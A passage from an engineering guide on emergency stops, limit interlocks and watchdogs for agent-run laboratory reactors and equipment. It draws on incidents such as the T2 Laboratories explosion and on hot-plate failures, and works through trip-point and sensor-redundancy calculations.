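The liquid could therefore go from 80 °C to 155 °C with the heater off. The same mass of water would warm by only 36 °C, because water absorbs more than twice as much heat per kilogram for each degree it warms.

In an open vessel, the first 30 kJ would heat the solvent to its boiling point of 110 °C. At a typical 0.4 kJ per gram, the other 45 kJ would vaporise about 110 g of it, which for a solvent like toluene is nearly 40 litres of flammable vapour. In a sealed vessel, the pressure would rise instead.

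The time available depends on the speed of the reaction. Suppose it releases 50 W at 80 °C and its speed doubles with every 10 kelvin of warming. Without cooling, the liquid initially warms by 3 kelvin per minute. Allowing for the reagent used up as it warms, the liquid boils after about five minutes, when the reaction is releasing about 240 W.

Restoring the cooling just before then would not help. IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar* defines the "time of no return" as the moment after which the reactor cannot be cooled, even if the cooling system recovers. If the example circulator can remove at most 150 W, that moment comes after about four minutes, when the liquid is at about 100 °C. A backup pump that takes five minutes to start would therefore be too late.

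### What the stop should do to the reactor

The stop should turn off the heater and the dosing pump, because both add energy. It should leave the cooling on, and the stirrer too, because stirring carries hot liquid to the cold wall. *The Agitator Stopped! Now What?*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, points out that cooling weakens when the agitator (the stirrer) stops.

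A simple way to build this is to divide the equipment between two power supplies. The heater and dosing pump run on ordinary mains through the contactor. The coolant pump, stirrer, temperature sensors and data logger run on a battery-backed supply. A trip and a power cut then leave the reactor in the same state. Nobody should plug the heater into the backup supply.

The battery can be small. If the circulator's bath holds 5 kg of cold water, absorbing all 75 kJ warms the bath by less than 4 kelvin, so its refrigeration can stay off. A coolant pump and a stirrer that together draw 100 W need 100 watt-hours to run for an hour. Mains water could also provide the cooling, through a valve that springs open when it loses power, as long as the water pressure doesn't depend on an electric pump in the same building.

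The stop should shut off the dosing pump, keep the cooling on and leave the stirrer as it is, whether running or stopped. Starting a stopped stirrer could set off any unmixed reagent.

### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes an accident in which a reactor lost its cooling and had no ready backup. Despite its name, T2 was a manufacturer, and the accident happened at its production plant in Jacksonville, Florida, on 19 December 2007. The plant was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon (about 9,300-litre) reactor.

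The first step was to heat sodium metal with an organic reagent and a solvent until the sodium melted and reacted. The operator probably followed the usual procedure, turning off the heating at about 149 °C and starting the cooling at about 182 °C. The temperature kept rising, and at 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague call the owners to report a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the energy of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four employees, including one of the owners, and injured 32 people.

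The cooling system injected city water into a jacket around the reactor, where the water boiled and left as steam. The investigators concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, but they did not establish which part had failed. Many single faults could have disabled the system, such as a supply valve stuck shut, a drain valve stuck open, or a loss of the compressed air that moved both valves. T2 did no preventive maintenance on the cooling system and ran its components until they broke.

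The site had a second source of water, but the operator could not use it immediately in an emergency. Under earlier operating procedures, operators were to fully open the supply valve and a manual bypass if the cooling failed. The version in use that day had no instructions for a loss of cooling.

The Board then tested the recipe in sealed cells without enough cooling. The intended reaction accelerated rapidly at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C, the sodium also began to react with the solvent, heating the mixture by about 1,300 °C per minute and bursting the test cells.

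Losing cooling is usually less dangerous in a small laboratory reactor than in a plant, because the small reactor has more surface per litre through which to lose heat. One of the owners had developed the process in a one-litre reactor, running about 110 test batches. He reported no extreme heating, and the reactor sometimes needed heat but never cooling. A vessel of the same shape and 9,300 times the volume has about 21 times less surface per litre. The adiabatic figure, which assumes no heat loss, therefore overstates the temperature rise in a small reactor.

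The laboratory tests also never went above 193 °C, 6 degrees below the temperature at which the second reaction starts. An agent looking for a better yield could easily raise the temperature that far, and it would find no reason not to in the record of 110 uneventful runs.

### Quenching and venting

Backup cooling can fail too, so some reactions need protection that works without it. Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists emergency cooling, quenching, chemical inhibitors and pressure relief among the options, and recommends considering how much time is available.

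Quenching means adding something cold to absorb the heat, or something that stops the reaction. In the example reactor, 0.35 kg of solvent at 20 °C would keep the final temperature just below 100 °C, even if the reaction released all 75 kJ. The vessel must have room for the solvent, which has to arrive within the first few minutes. HSE's *Polymerisation runaway reaction, May 1992* lists the lack of a fast and effective way to add quench water as one of the plant's failings. Water is unsuitable for some reactions, including T2's, which used sodium, a metal that reacts violently with water.

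A quench valve that opens when it loses power is fail-safe, but it ruins the experiment at every power cut. A valve that needs power to open avoids this but depends on a battery during the cut. If the laboratory already relies on a battery for cooling and stirring, the valve that opens without power is the better choice, despite the occasional lost batch, because one dead battery then can't disable the cooling, stirring and quench valve together.

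Venting lets vapour out before the pressure can burst the vessel, and it removes heat because boiling off solvent takes energy. This works only if the vent opens early enough and is large enough. T2's reactor had a rupture disk, a thin plate designed to break at about 28 bar. The Board calculated that no relief device of any size at that setting was likely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A disk set at about 5 bar would probably have relieved the first reaction and prevented the second. T2 had sized the disk for the gas produced in normal operation.

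Undersized vents are still a problem. Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion* covers a fatal accident in November 2024, in which pressure in a 2,500-gallon reactor built up faster than its relief system could handle. A laboratory vent also needs to lead somewhere safe, such as a condenser and a catch tank, because 40 litres of solvent vapour in a fume cupboard could cause the fire that the stop is supposed to prevent.

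### Safe states for common laboratory equipment

The table below gives a reasonable starting point for each type of equipment, but the hazard analysis for a particular experiment may call for something else.

| Equipment | What the stop should do | What should stay on or locked | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | Cut its power | Temperature sensor, and any cooling a reaction needs | No new energy enters, but hot parts keep giving off heat |
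| Dosing pump | Stop the pump and close a spring-shut valve | Stirrer, if it is already turning | Liquid can siphon through some stopped pumps |
| Robot arm holding a vessel | Slow the arm, apply its brakes, then cut motor power | Gripper, which should hold without power or compressed air | An unpowered arm can sag, and an open gripper drops the vessel |
| Flammable or toxic gas supply | Close a spring-shut valve at the source | Extraction fan and gas detector | The fan clears gas that has already escaped |
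| Laser | Close a shutter across the beam and cut power to the laser | Nothing, in most cases | The beam ends at once, but capacitors in a pulsed laser can hold a dangerous charge |
| Centrifuge | Brake the rotor, then cut motor power | Lid lock, which should hold without power | The rotor can spin for minutes after losing power |
| Vacuum furnace | Cut the heating and keep the chamber sealed | Cooling water | Air can ignite hot material, and heat can destroy the seals |
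| Incubator | Cut the heater and close any gas supply | Temperature alarm | Overheating or leaking gas can harm people, though the cultures may die |
| Biosafety cabinet | Halt any robot inside and close any gas supply | Fan, on backup power | The airflow keeps infectious droplets out of the room |

Some of these safe states create hazards. *Stop Categories* warns that vertical axes can collapse when they lose power and may need a mechanical brake. But a brake that holds a vessel up can also trap a person's hand against a bench, so people nearby need a way to release it manually. Closing a nitrogen valve may start a fire if the gas is keeping air away from a reactive material, but nitrogen leaking into a small room can suffocate people. A laboratory that uses nitrogen to protect a material can keep a small, fixed flow running and have an oxygen sensor close the main supply.

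A single relay that cuts power to a whole bench cannot put both an incubator and a biosafety cabinet in a safe state, because the incubator's heater must be off while the cabinet's fan must be on. The two often stand side by side and may share a socket.

### When the power comes back

Heaters and dosing pumps should stay off when power returns. A latching circuit does this with one extra contact. Pressing a start button sends current to the contactor's coil, the contactor closes, and the extra contact on it keeps the current flowing after the button is released. When the power fails, the contactor opens and breaks its own supply. The returning power then has no path to the coil until someone presses the button again. (Who may do so is a matter for the laboratory's reset rules.)

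The latch controls only the power supply. Some instruments resume their last setting when power returns, and a restarted computer may resend queued commands. Whoever installs the equipment can test this by pulling the plug during a harmless run.

Restarting a stopped stirrer can be the most dangerous step. AIChE's *What if Your Agitator Fails?* (2018) describes a German plant in 1993 where the stirrer was off while the reagent was added. The batch normally needed cooling, but this time it needed steam to stay warm, a sign that little was reacting. When the stirrer started, the temperature quickly rose above 160 °C, and a relief valve released 10 cubic metres of the contents over the surrounding area, including nearby homes. The Failure Knowledge Database's *Explosion of 5-t-butyl-m-xylene on restarting an agitator during the nitration reaction* describes a worker in Osaka in 1970 who found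 the stirrer stopped, shut off the feed and restarted the stirrer. He then remembered the danger and stopped it again, but the reactor soon exploded.

An agent might easily make the same mistake, because restarting a stopped device is a sensible response to most faults. A hardware latch on the stirrer prevents the agent from restarting it.

AIChE recommends that, before restarting the stirrer, operators find out how long it was off, what went into the vessel during that time, and how the temperature and pressure changed. The data logger therefore belongs on the backup supply. Its record also helps operators estimate how much the unreacted material could still heat the liquid. Suppose the pump added 0.5 mol and the measured heat accounts for only 0.2 mol. The other 0.3 mol can still release 45 kJ and warm the liquid by 45 kelvin. Restarting the stirrer at 80 °C could take the liquid to 125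 °C, past its boiling point, while restarting at 25 °C could take it only to 70 °C.

Cooling the reactor first is therefore sensible, as long as no more reagent is added while it is cold. AIChE's *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2018) reports a 1996 explosion at a British dye factory. The batch had overheated, so the operators stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25 °C, below its normal range of 30 to 40 °C, and then resumed the feed. About 30% of the reagent is thought to have built up unreacted while the batch was too cold. Later studies suggested that this buildup might not have been enough to cause the runaway without another source of heat, such as a steam leak.

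A reactor can also explode because someone cancels its safe state too early. *Chemical plant explosion caused by runaway reaction after stirring was suspended*, a report by Japan's occupational safety institute (JNIOSH), describes such a case at a plant making resorcin, an adhesive material. After a fault cut off the steam supply, an emergency shutdown stopped the air feeding the reaction, turned on emergency cooling water and stirred the reactor with nitrogen bubbles. About 70 minutes later, a worker released the interlock, and this automatically stopped the nitrogen. The cooling coil was in the lower part of the reactor, so without stirring the upper part grew hotter. The reactor exploded about an hour and a half after the release, killing one worker.

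JNIOSH recommended that cancelling a shutdown should never stop the nitrogen automatically, and that workers should first check a set criterion, such as how fast the temperature is falling. Likewise, resetting the heater's contactor on the example reactor should leave the cooling and stirring unchanged.

Very short power cuts need the same care. If the computer has a battery and the stirrer does not, a one-second cut can stop the stirrer while the agent continues the experiment without responding to the change. A sensor on the stirrer shaft can detect this and shut off the dosing pump, as long as it measures the shaft's rotation and not just whether the motor has power.

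## Building a limit interlock

A limit interlock has three parts: a sensor, logic that compares its reading with a fixed limit, and a final element. For the example reactor, these could be a second thermometer in the liquid, a small electronic limiter, and contactors in the heater's supply. The main aim is that no single fault can both overheat the liquid and disable the interlock.

### A separate sensor

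Texas Tech University's *Safety Issues of Hotplate Heating Controls* describes a fire that shows why the interlock needs its own sensor. A thermocouple (a temperature sensor) malfunctioned, and an oil bath overheated. The container broke and the oil ignited. An interlock wired to the same thermocouple would have received the same wrong reading.

Two probes in one clamp can slip out of the liquid together, so the interlock's probe also needs its own clamp. In a row of identical reactors, swapping two cables would connect two interlocks to the wrong vessels. The University of Chicago's *Hot Plate Lessons Learned* (2021), which followed two incidents there, recommends marking wires that someone could confuse, for example with coloured tape. Warming a probe by hand shows which limiter it is connected to.

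Sensor faults should trip the stop where possible. The resistance of a platinum thermometer rises with temperature, so a broken wire gives the same signal as extreme heat and trips the stop. A short circuit gives the same signal as extreme cold, so the limiter should also trip on impossibly low readings, such as −50 °C in a heated room.

### Logic with a fixed limit

The limiter only compares the reading with a fixed limit, meaning one that no command can change. It holds a pair of contacts closed while the reading is below the limit, and otherwise lets them open. The RCT 5 digital, a stirring hot plate from the German manufacturer IKA, has a safety limit that the user sets with a screwdriver. A computer can read this limit but has no command to change it. According to IKA's *Heat Safely*, only adjustment by hand with a tool gives the full independence required by IEC 61010-2-010, the safety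 standard for laboratory heating equipment. IKA has a product to sell, but its argument is sound for equipment run by an agent, because the agent has no command that could change the limit.

The limiter's contacts usually feed a safety relay, a ready-made module that switches the contactors. The module contains duplicate relays, so one welded contact inside it cannot keep the output on. It checks these relays before each restart. One module can serve the over-temperature limiter, a door switch and an emergency stop button.

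Installations with many inputs often use a safety PLC, a programmable logic controller with duplicated processing and self-checks. Intertek (2018) lists the conditions for using one in combustion safety under NFPA 86, the US standard for ovens and furnaces. An outside body must certify the controller to safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or higher, the owner must restrict access to its safety logic, and the controller may not replace manual emergency switches. The reactor has one temperature and one limit, so a safety PLC would only add a program to check.

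### Two contactors in series

The history of hot plates shows why an electronic switch is a poor final element. On 2 April 2014, an explosion and fire destroyed a fume hood at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The hood contained only a stirring hot plate and a closed 250 ml flask of hexane, a flammable solvent. The stirrer was on, but the heating control was off and nobody was in the room. Forensic analysis confirmed that the plate had started heating by itself.

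Pickel, Mathews and Brown (2019), in *Catching up with runaway hot plates*, explain how a hot plate can overheat even with its heat control at "off". On many plates, the control only sends a signal to a microprocessor, which switches the heater's current through a triac, a solid-state switch. When a triac fails, it commonly short-circuits. Mains current then flows to the heater regardless of the microprocessor's commands, and the plate heats to its maximum temperature.

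A contactor opens a physical gap in the circuit, but its contacts can weld together. The usual solution is to put two in series, so that either can turn off the heater. But if one welds, the other still turns off the heater, and nobody notices the fault until the second one welds too.

Mirror contacts solve this. A mirror contact is a small auxiliary contact that, as Schneider Electric explains, will not close while one of the contactor's power contacts is closed. The designer wires the mirror contacts of both contactors into the safety relay's reset circuit. Suppose contactor A has welded when the reactor overheats:

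1. The limiter opens its contacts, and the safety relay cuts the current to both coils.
2. Contactor B opens and the heater goes off. Contactor A stays closed.
3. A's mirror contact therefore stays open, which breaks the reset circuit.
4. Pressing the reset button does nothing until someone replaces A.

The check can detect a weld only when the contactors switch. If the stop never trips, a weld can go unnoticed for years, so the laboratory has to switch the contactors deliberately from time to time.

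The safety relay should latch after a trip, as the heater's supply does after a power cut. Otherwise, a reactor with its heater stuck on would cool below the limit, reheat and trip again all night, overshooting the limit each time. For one of its laboratory ovens, Heraeus instructs the user to disconnect the oven after a trip, find and remove the cause, press a button to release the cut-out, and only then turn the oven on. On equipment run by an agent, that button has to be physical.

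*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) gives tested circuit patterns, worked out down to component level. The guide is free from Germany's institute for occupational safety.

### Setting the trip point

The liquid keeps getting hotter after it reaches the trip point, so the trip point has to be lower than the dangerous temperature. Suppose the laboratory replaces the reactor's solvent with a liquid of the same heat capacity that starts to decompose at 120 °C, and heats it with a 500 W hot plate. If the heater sticks on, the liquid warms by 0.5 kelvin per second.

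A probe inside a protective sleeve responds late. If its lag is 10 seconds, its reading during a steady rise is 0.5 × 10 = 5 kelvin too low. The plate is also hotter than the liquid, and after the contactors open it goes on giving up heat. If it passes 10 kJ to a liquid that needs 1 kJ per kelvin, the liquid warms by another 10 kelvin. The highest safe trip point, before any allowance for sensor error, is therefore

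120 − 5 − 10 = 105 °C.

In general,

trip point ≤ danger point − r · t − E ÷ C − e,

where r is the rate of warming, t the total delay, E the heat still to come from the plate, C the heat capacity of the liquid and e the largest error of the sensor and limiter. With an error of 2 kelvin, the limit is 103 °C. The relay and contactors add perhaps a tenth of a second, which makes no difference here.

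A laboratory can measure E by heating 0.5 kg of water in the vessel at full power, opening the contactors at about 70 °C and noting how much further the water warms. That much water takes about 2.1 kJ to warm by 1 kelvin, so a rise of 5 kelvin means the plate gave up about 10 kJ. In the same run, a fast bare thermometer beside the interlock's probe shows how far the probe lags.

The trip point also needs to be well above normal working temperatures. For the original solvent, which boils at 110 °C, the same calculation gives a trip point of 93 °C, only 13 kelvin above the normal 80 °C. An agent exploring higher temperatures would soon reach it, but with the same heater, a higher trip point would cut the power too late. A 100 W heater would help, because the liquid would warm by only 1 kelvin during the lag and the plate would run cooler. If the plate then held 2 kJ, the solvent's trip point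 could be raised to 105 °C.

These margins cover only heat from the heater. They are far too small for the 75 kelvin rise calculated earlier for a runaway reaction, which the cooling has to handle.

### One sensor, two or three

A single sensor can miss a real danger or cause a spurious trip. Adding sensors can reduce either kind of failure, depending on how many must agree before the interlock trips.

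The table assumes that each sensor misses one demand in 100, gives a false high reading once in five years, and fails independently of the others. It also assumes that the laboratory replaces a faulty sensor within a week.

| Arrangement | Demands missed | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | Once in 5 years |
| Either of two can trip | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 2.5 years |
| Both of two must agree | 1 in 50 | Once in about 650 years |
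| Two of three must agree | 1 in about 3,400 | Once in about 220 years |

If p is the chance that one sensor misses a demand, two sensors that can each trip the stop both miss it with probability p². If the stop instead requires two of three sensors to trip, it fails when any of the three pairs misses, which has a probability of about 3p². False stops are rarer with this arrangement because two sensors would have to read falsely high in the same week.

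For the reactor, letting either of two sensors trip the stop is probably best, since a spurious trip loses one batch. Requiring two of three sensors to agree makes more sense for a month-long furnace run. It also lets someone replace a sensor without stopping the equipment.

These figures are optimistic, because one splash or one bad calibration can affect every sensor at once. They also leave out the rest of the stop chain, whose total PFD is roughly the sum of the PFDs of its parts, as long as each is small. With 0.01 for one sensor, 0.001 for the safety relay and 0.01 for one contactor, the total is 0.021, slightly above the target of 0.02 from the earlier calculation. Adding either a second sensor or a second contactor lowers it to about 0.011, and adding both lowers it to about 0.0012. Fitting a third sensor while keeping a single contactor would waste money, because the total would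 stay at about 0.011.

### Hot plates and ovens

Other laboratories have had cases like the one at Oak Ridge. In April 2017, members of the American Chemical Society's safety division asked colleagues about hot-plate failures. Of the 25 people who replied, 21 reported a total of 40 events. Pickel and colleagues report that 13 were spontaneous heating, 19 were uncontrolled heating, and 8 were other malfunctions. A failure rate cannot be calculated from the survey, because nobody knows how many hot plates the respondents' institutions had, and people who had seen a failure were more likely to reply. But the survey does show that the fault affects several brands, and one laboratory model was less than three months old. North Dakota State University's *Safety Flash* (2022) adds that cold, moisture and corrosive vapour make processor failures more likely.

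A hot plate's indicator light can't be relied on to show that the heater is off. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Hot Plate Switch Failure* (2005) describes a researcher who turned the dial to zero, felt it click and saw the light go out. The heater stayed on, and a beaker of oil caught fire. An agent that queries the status of such a plate may well get the same false reading.

Extra thermometers do not help unless they are connected to a final element. In January 2016, a hot plate at the University of Pennsylvania overshot its 80 °C target and caused a small fire while a thermocouple and a second thermometer were monitoring it. A student was there, and someone quickly put the fire out. For unattended heating, which a self-driving laboratory does most nights, the university now requires equipment with independent control circuits and safety set-points.

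Pickel and colleagues prefer replacing the failure-prone models. They also recommend switched outlets for hot plates in glove boxes and fume hoods, where nobody can reach the plug. Putting the interlock's contactors in that outlet lets the interlock cut the power automatically. However, if the hot plate has a built-in stirrer, a trip also stops the stirrer, which the reactor may still need. A separate stirrer on the backup supply would keep running.

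Many ovens and better hot plates have a built-in adjustable cut-out, but it protects the experiment only if someone adjusts it. The cut-out on the Heraeus oven protects both the oven and its contents when set slightly above the working temperature, but only the oven when turned all the way up. The IKA RCT basic hot plate ships with its limit set to 360 °C, according to the University of Minnesota (2021), so a solvent at 80 °C has almost no protection unless someone lowers the limit with the adjustment screw.

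The University of Minnesota recommends setting the limit at least 25 °C below the liquid's flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour can ignite, and the working temperature at least 10 °C below the limit. Toluene, a solvent much like the one in the example reactor, has a flash point of about 4 °C, so by this rule nobody should heat it on a hot plate. Anyone who does cannot rely on a temperature limit to prevent ignition and needs other protection, such as a closed vessel filled with nitrogen.

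Setting the limit can be fiddly. For a simpler model, the RH basic 2, IKA's *Limiter of safety temperature* tells the user to find the right screw position by trial and error. Two people could easily set different limits this way, so it is worth measuring the temperature at which the plate actually cuts out.

### Pressure and gas

The same pattern works for pressure and gas, with a valve that springs shut as the final element. A pressure sensor should connect directly to the vessel, because if the agent closes a valve between them, the sensor will show a steady, safe pressure while the vessel fills.

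Gas detection needs a trip-point calculation too. Suppose a hydrogen line runs through a 100-litre unventilated cabinet, and a narrow orifice limits the flow to 2 litres per minute. If the line breaks, the average concentration rises by about 2 percentage points per minute. A detector that takes 30 seconds to respond lets in 1 percentage point. Another 0.2 litres escapes from the pipe after the valve shuts, if the pipe holds 20 ml at 10 bar. Hydrogen can burn at 4% in air, so the trip point has to be below

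4 − 1 − 0.2 = 2.8%.

That figure is for perfectly mixed gas. The concentration will be much higher close to the leak, so laboratories usually set detectors at a quarter of the flammable limit or less, here 1%. The detector belongs near the top of the cabinet because hydrogen rises.

A dead gas sensor can give the same reading as clean air. Many detectors send a small current, typically 4 milliamps, to indicate zero gas, so that a cut cable, which carries no current, can trip the interlock. But a sensor poisoned by a chemical may still send 4 milliamps, and the only way to find out is to expose it to test gas.

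### Robot enclosures

On a robot enclosure, the sensor is a door switch or a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening), and the final elements cut power to the arm's motors. *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists both kinds of guard, though it still cites a 1992 standard. It also cites studies in Sweden and Japan indicating that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance or adjustment, when people are close to the arm.

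An agent makes it more dangerous to reach in, because an arm that looks idle may start moving at any moment. A person may reach in to pick up a fallen vial while the agent is waiting for a measurement before sending the next move. Opening the door therefore has to cut the power even if nothing is moving.

Closing the door should not restart the arm. In one case that OSHA describes, a worker accidentally tripped the power switch of a robot that a colleague was servicing, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. The reset button should be outside the enclosure, where the person pressing it can see everywhere that someone could be.

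A light curtain has to be far enough from the arm that the arm stops before a hand can reach it. If the arm takes half a second to stop and a hand moves at 2 metres per second, the curtain has to be at least 1 metre from the nearest moving part. Few laboratory benches have that much room. A door that stays locked until the arm has stopped can be much closer.

The simplest device for protecting equipment is often a block of metal. OSHA's list includes mechanical limiting devices, which restrict how far an arm can travel. If two arms can't reach the same space, they can't collide there, whatever coordinates the agent sends.

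### Laser shutters at SLAC

The *Laser Safety Systems Technical Basis Document* (2023) from SLAC, a US national accelerator laboratory in California, gives an unusually complete set of interlock requirements for a research laboratory. It covers Class 3B and Class 4 lasers, the most hazardous classes.

The requirements grow with the hazard. For the weakest Class 3B lasers, SLAC requires a locked entrance, a master key and written procedures. Stronger Class 3B lasers also need an interlocked entrance and a warning device. Class 4 lasers also need emergency-off buttons and position sensors on their shutters. The top level covers lasers above 100 W average power or 10 J per pulse, and complex systems. If a beam at this level could reach an uncontrolled area, two redundant shutters must block its path.

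A safety shutter must close when it loses power or its control signal. It must have a sensor that detects when it is in the beam, and it should have another that detects when it is out. Together, the sensors can reveal three faults: both are active, neither is active, or the shutter is not in the beam after a request to close. In SLAC's example logic, any of these faults closes every shutter, disables the laser power supplies and sounds an alarm. The position sensors serve the same purpose as mirror contacts on a contactor.

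The interlock circuit must also fail safe. The laser goes into a safe state if someone pulls out an input connector, the circuit loses power, or the PLC stops running. SLAC recommends a warning sign that alternates between two messages, so that people can tell from a frozen sign that the controller has stopped.

SLAC also tries to avoid unnecessary trips. A sudden loss of power is bad for some lasers, so the system should close the shutters and leave the power supplies on where that is safe enough. An emergency stop must still disable both. Where the entrance is away from the beam, a valid badge unlocks the door and suspends its interlock for about 20 seconds, so people can come and go without causing a trip. When the interlock does trip, the fault latches.

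Two of SLAC's requirements especially suit laboratories run by agents, though SLAC did not write them for that purpose. First, safety shutters should be separate from "control shutters", which open and close the beam during an experiment. The two kinds should not share hardware such as a controller, and the safety system should not operate the control shutters. An agent can then operate a control shutter freely without any connection to the safety shutter behind it. Second, the system should not allow remote control of laser hazards while workers are in the area, unless there are extra safeguards. An agent's commands count as remote control even if its computer is in the next room.

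The document describes what the systems should do but does not report how often they have failed, so it is better evidence of good design practice than of reliability.

### Checking the protection in a bought instrument

Many instruments already contain a limit interlock. The buyer needs to know which faults it covers, and can find most of this information in the manual. This table uses the example of the RCT 5 digital, whose manual is more detailed than most.

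| Question | Answer for the RCT 5 digital | What it means for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| What does the limit apply to? | The temperature of the heating plate | The liquid can overheat from its own reaction while the plate stays below the limit |
| Is there a separate sensor? | Yes, and heating stops if the two plate sensors differ by more than 40 kelvin | A smaller error in one of them may go unnoticed |
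| Is there a separate switch? | Yes, a safety relay as well as the triac | A shorted triac alone should not cause a runaway |
| How accurate is the limit? | Within 10 °C | The trip-point calculation has to subtract 10 kelvin |
| Can a command change the limit? | The manual lists none | An agent can read the limit but not raise it |
| What happens after a power cut? | In "mode B", heating resumes if it was on before | A command can select mode B, so the outlet needs its own latch |

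The plate can also detect when its probe is outside the liquid by checking whether the reading rises after heating starts. The factory setting allows five minutes for the reading to rise. In the example reactor, a 500 W heater could warm the liquid by 150 kelvin in that time if nothing boiled, so the check is too slow to count as protection.

*Heat Safely* overstates the protection when it claims that the separate circuit ensures the liquid's critical temperature "can never be exceeded". The circuit cannot control heat from a reaction, and the manual has an error code for a safety relay that fails to open.

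A certificate also doesn't guarantee that a hotplate's off switch disconnects the heater. IKA declares that its RCT 5 hotplate conforms to the European version of IEC 61010-2-010, yet the manual states that only pulling out the plug disconnects it from the mains. In 2016, someone asked the committee responsible for the US version to require a mechanical switch that disconnects the heater when the control is at "off". According to Pickel and colleagues, the committee considered the request in 2017 and took no action because it believed the standard already dealt with the hazard.

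The buyer can test some of this on the day the instrument arrives. IKA's test for the RCT 5 is to heat the plate above 100 °C and turn the safety limit down to its minimum, which should produce an error code and stop the heating. A surface thermometer at the centre of the plate can show whether the limit trips at the temperature on the display. The power-cut test described earlier shows whether the plate resumes heating. The buyer should also ask the manufacturer for a circuit diagram and a PFD.

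If the manufacturer can't supply a PFD, a cautious laboratory might assume 0.1 for a circuit that passes these tests. An external interlock would then need a PFD of only 0.2 to reach the reactor's target of 0.02 for a stuck heater, provided nothing can disable both the circuit and the interlock.

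## Building a watchdog

If the controller of the example reactor freezes with the heater on, the limit interlock does not act until the liquid reaches 105 °C. The 500 W hot plate warms the liquid, which decomposes at 120 °C, by 0.5 kelvin per second, so going from 80 °C to the trip point takes 50 seconds. A watchdog can cut the power within a few seconds of the freeze. It can also stop a dosing pump that the controller left running, which a temperature limit cannot detect until the reagent starts to react.

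In most electronic devices, a watchdog restarts the processor. A restarted laboratory program might go straight back to heating, so the reactor's watchdog should open the contactors instead. The easiest way is to wire its output contacts in series with the limiter's, so that either device can trip the safety relay. The watchdog holds its contacts closed only while heartbeats arrive, and they open if it loses power. Each heartbeat should be a change of voltage, because a frozen computer can leave an output switched on indefinitely.

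The safety relay must stay latched after a watchdog trip, even if the heartbeats resume. Ganssle, in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, recalls a gauge that measured the thickness of hot steel with gamma rays. Its program crashed, and the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source. But the crashed program was still running code, and its signals caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter while a vice-president had his head in the beam's path.

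### Three types of watchdog

A simple watchdog restarts its countdown at every heartbeat, however soon the heartbeat arrives. A windowed watchdog also trips if a heartbeat comes too early. Koopman (2015), in *How Long Should You Set Your Watchdog Timer*, works out the window for a water heater. Its control loop starts every 100 milliseconds, takes between 40 and 75 milliseconds, and sends a heartbeat when it finishes. The shortest gap between heartbeats occurs when a fast run follows a slow one:

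(100 − 75) + 40 = 65 milliseconds.

The longest occurs when a slow run follows a fast one:

(100 − 40) + 75 = 135 milliseconds.

The watchdog should therefore accept a heartbeat only between 65 and 135 milliseconds after the last one.

A question-and-answer watchdog sends the controller a number and checks that it returns the correct result of a calculation. Texas Instruments (2024) describes a version with a four-byte answer, in which each byte must arrive in order and on time. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* describes an eight-bit version. The processor checks whether an odd number of the fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth bits, counting from the right, are 1. If so, the new bit is 1; otherwise it is 0. The processor then shifts the number one place to the left, dropping the leftmost bit, and puts the new bit on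 the right. For example, 10110010 becomes 01100101. The sequence runs through all 255 non-zero values before it repeats, so a processor that keeps sending an old answer soon fails the check.

The table shows what each type detects. The last column gives the highest fault coverage that IEC 61508-2 allows a designer to claim, according to Analog Devices.

| Watchdog | Detects | Misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
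| Simple | Frozen program, crashed computer, cut cable | A stuck loop that sends heartbeats as fast as it can | Low |
| Windowed | The same faults, and heartbeats that come too early | Steps that run in the wrong order but on time | Medium |
| Windowed, with a check on the order of steps | The same faults, and steps that are missing or out of order | A processor that calculates wrongly | High |
| Question-and-answer | Silence, bad timing and a processor that calculates wrongly | A bad setting or sensor that leaves the calculation correct | No separate rating |

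To check that its steps run in order, the program adds a marker to a list at each one and sends the heartbeat only if the list is complete and in the right order.

*Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) recommends a watchdog outside the processor chip, with its own clock and a reliable power supply. The reactor takes tens of seconds to overheat, so a simple external watchdog is probably enough. The heartbeat has to come from the right part of the program, though, because even a more elaborate watchdog can't correct for one sent from the wrong part.

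### Where the heartbeat should come from

The heartbeat should come from the loop that controls the heater, at the end of each cycle:

1. Read the thermometer, and check that the reading is new and plausible.
2. Decide whether the heater should be on, and switch the relay.
3. Check that the relay switched, for example by measuring the heater's current.
4. Send one heartbeat.

If any step fails or never finishes, the loop sends no heartbeat. This order lets the watchdog catch some faults besides a freeze. If the relay has welded shut, for example, current still flows after the loop has switched the heater off, so the loop sends no heartbeat and the watchdog opens the contactors.

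A common mistake is to send the heartbeat from a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the loop. If the loop hangs while waiting for a thermometer reading with the heater on, the thread still sends a heartbeat every second, so the watchdog never trips. Koopman's *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014) criticises the equivalent practice in small processors, where a hardware timer interrupts the program regularly to send the heartbeat. Microchip's *Intended Use of the Watchdog* allows such an interrupt only if it first checks that the various parts of the program have run correctly.

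Sending the heartbeat at the start of each cycle is also a mistake. Koopman points out that this proves only that the task starts, so the watchdog would not detect a task that fails halfway through every cycle.

If separate tasks control the temperature, the dosing pump and the stirrer, the heartbeat has to depend on all three. Each task can set a flag when it finishes a cycle, and a small routine sends the heartbeat only when all three flags are set, then clears them. Koopman warns against a routine that sends heartbeats by default and stops only when it detects a problem. If the check hangs, it detects no problem and the heartbeats continue.

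Some programmers switch the watchdog off during long operations, such as a slow calibration. EmbeddedRelated's *Watchdog Timer Anti-patterns* warns that the program may crash during the operation and never switch the watchdog back on. It is safer to split the operation into short steps and send a heartbeat only after a full set of checks.

### An agent that goes quiet

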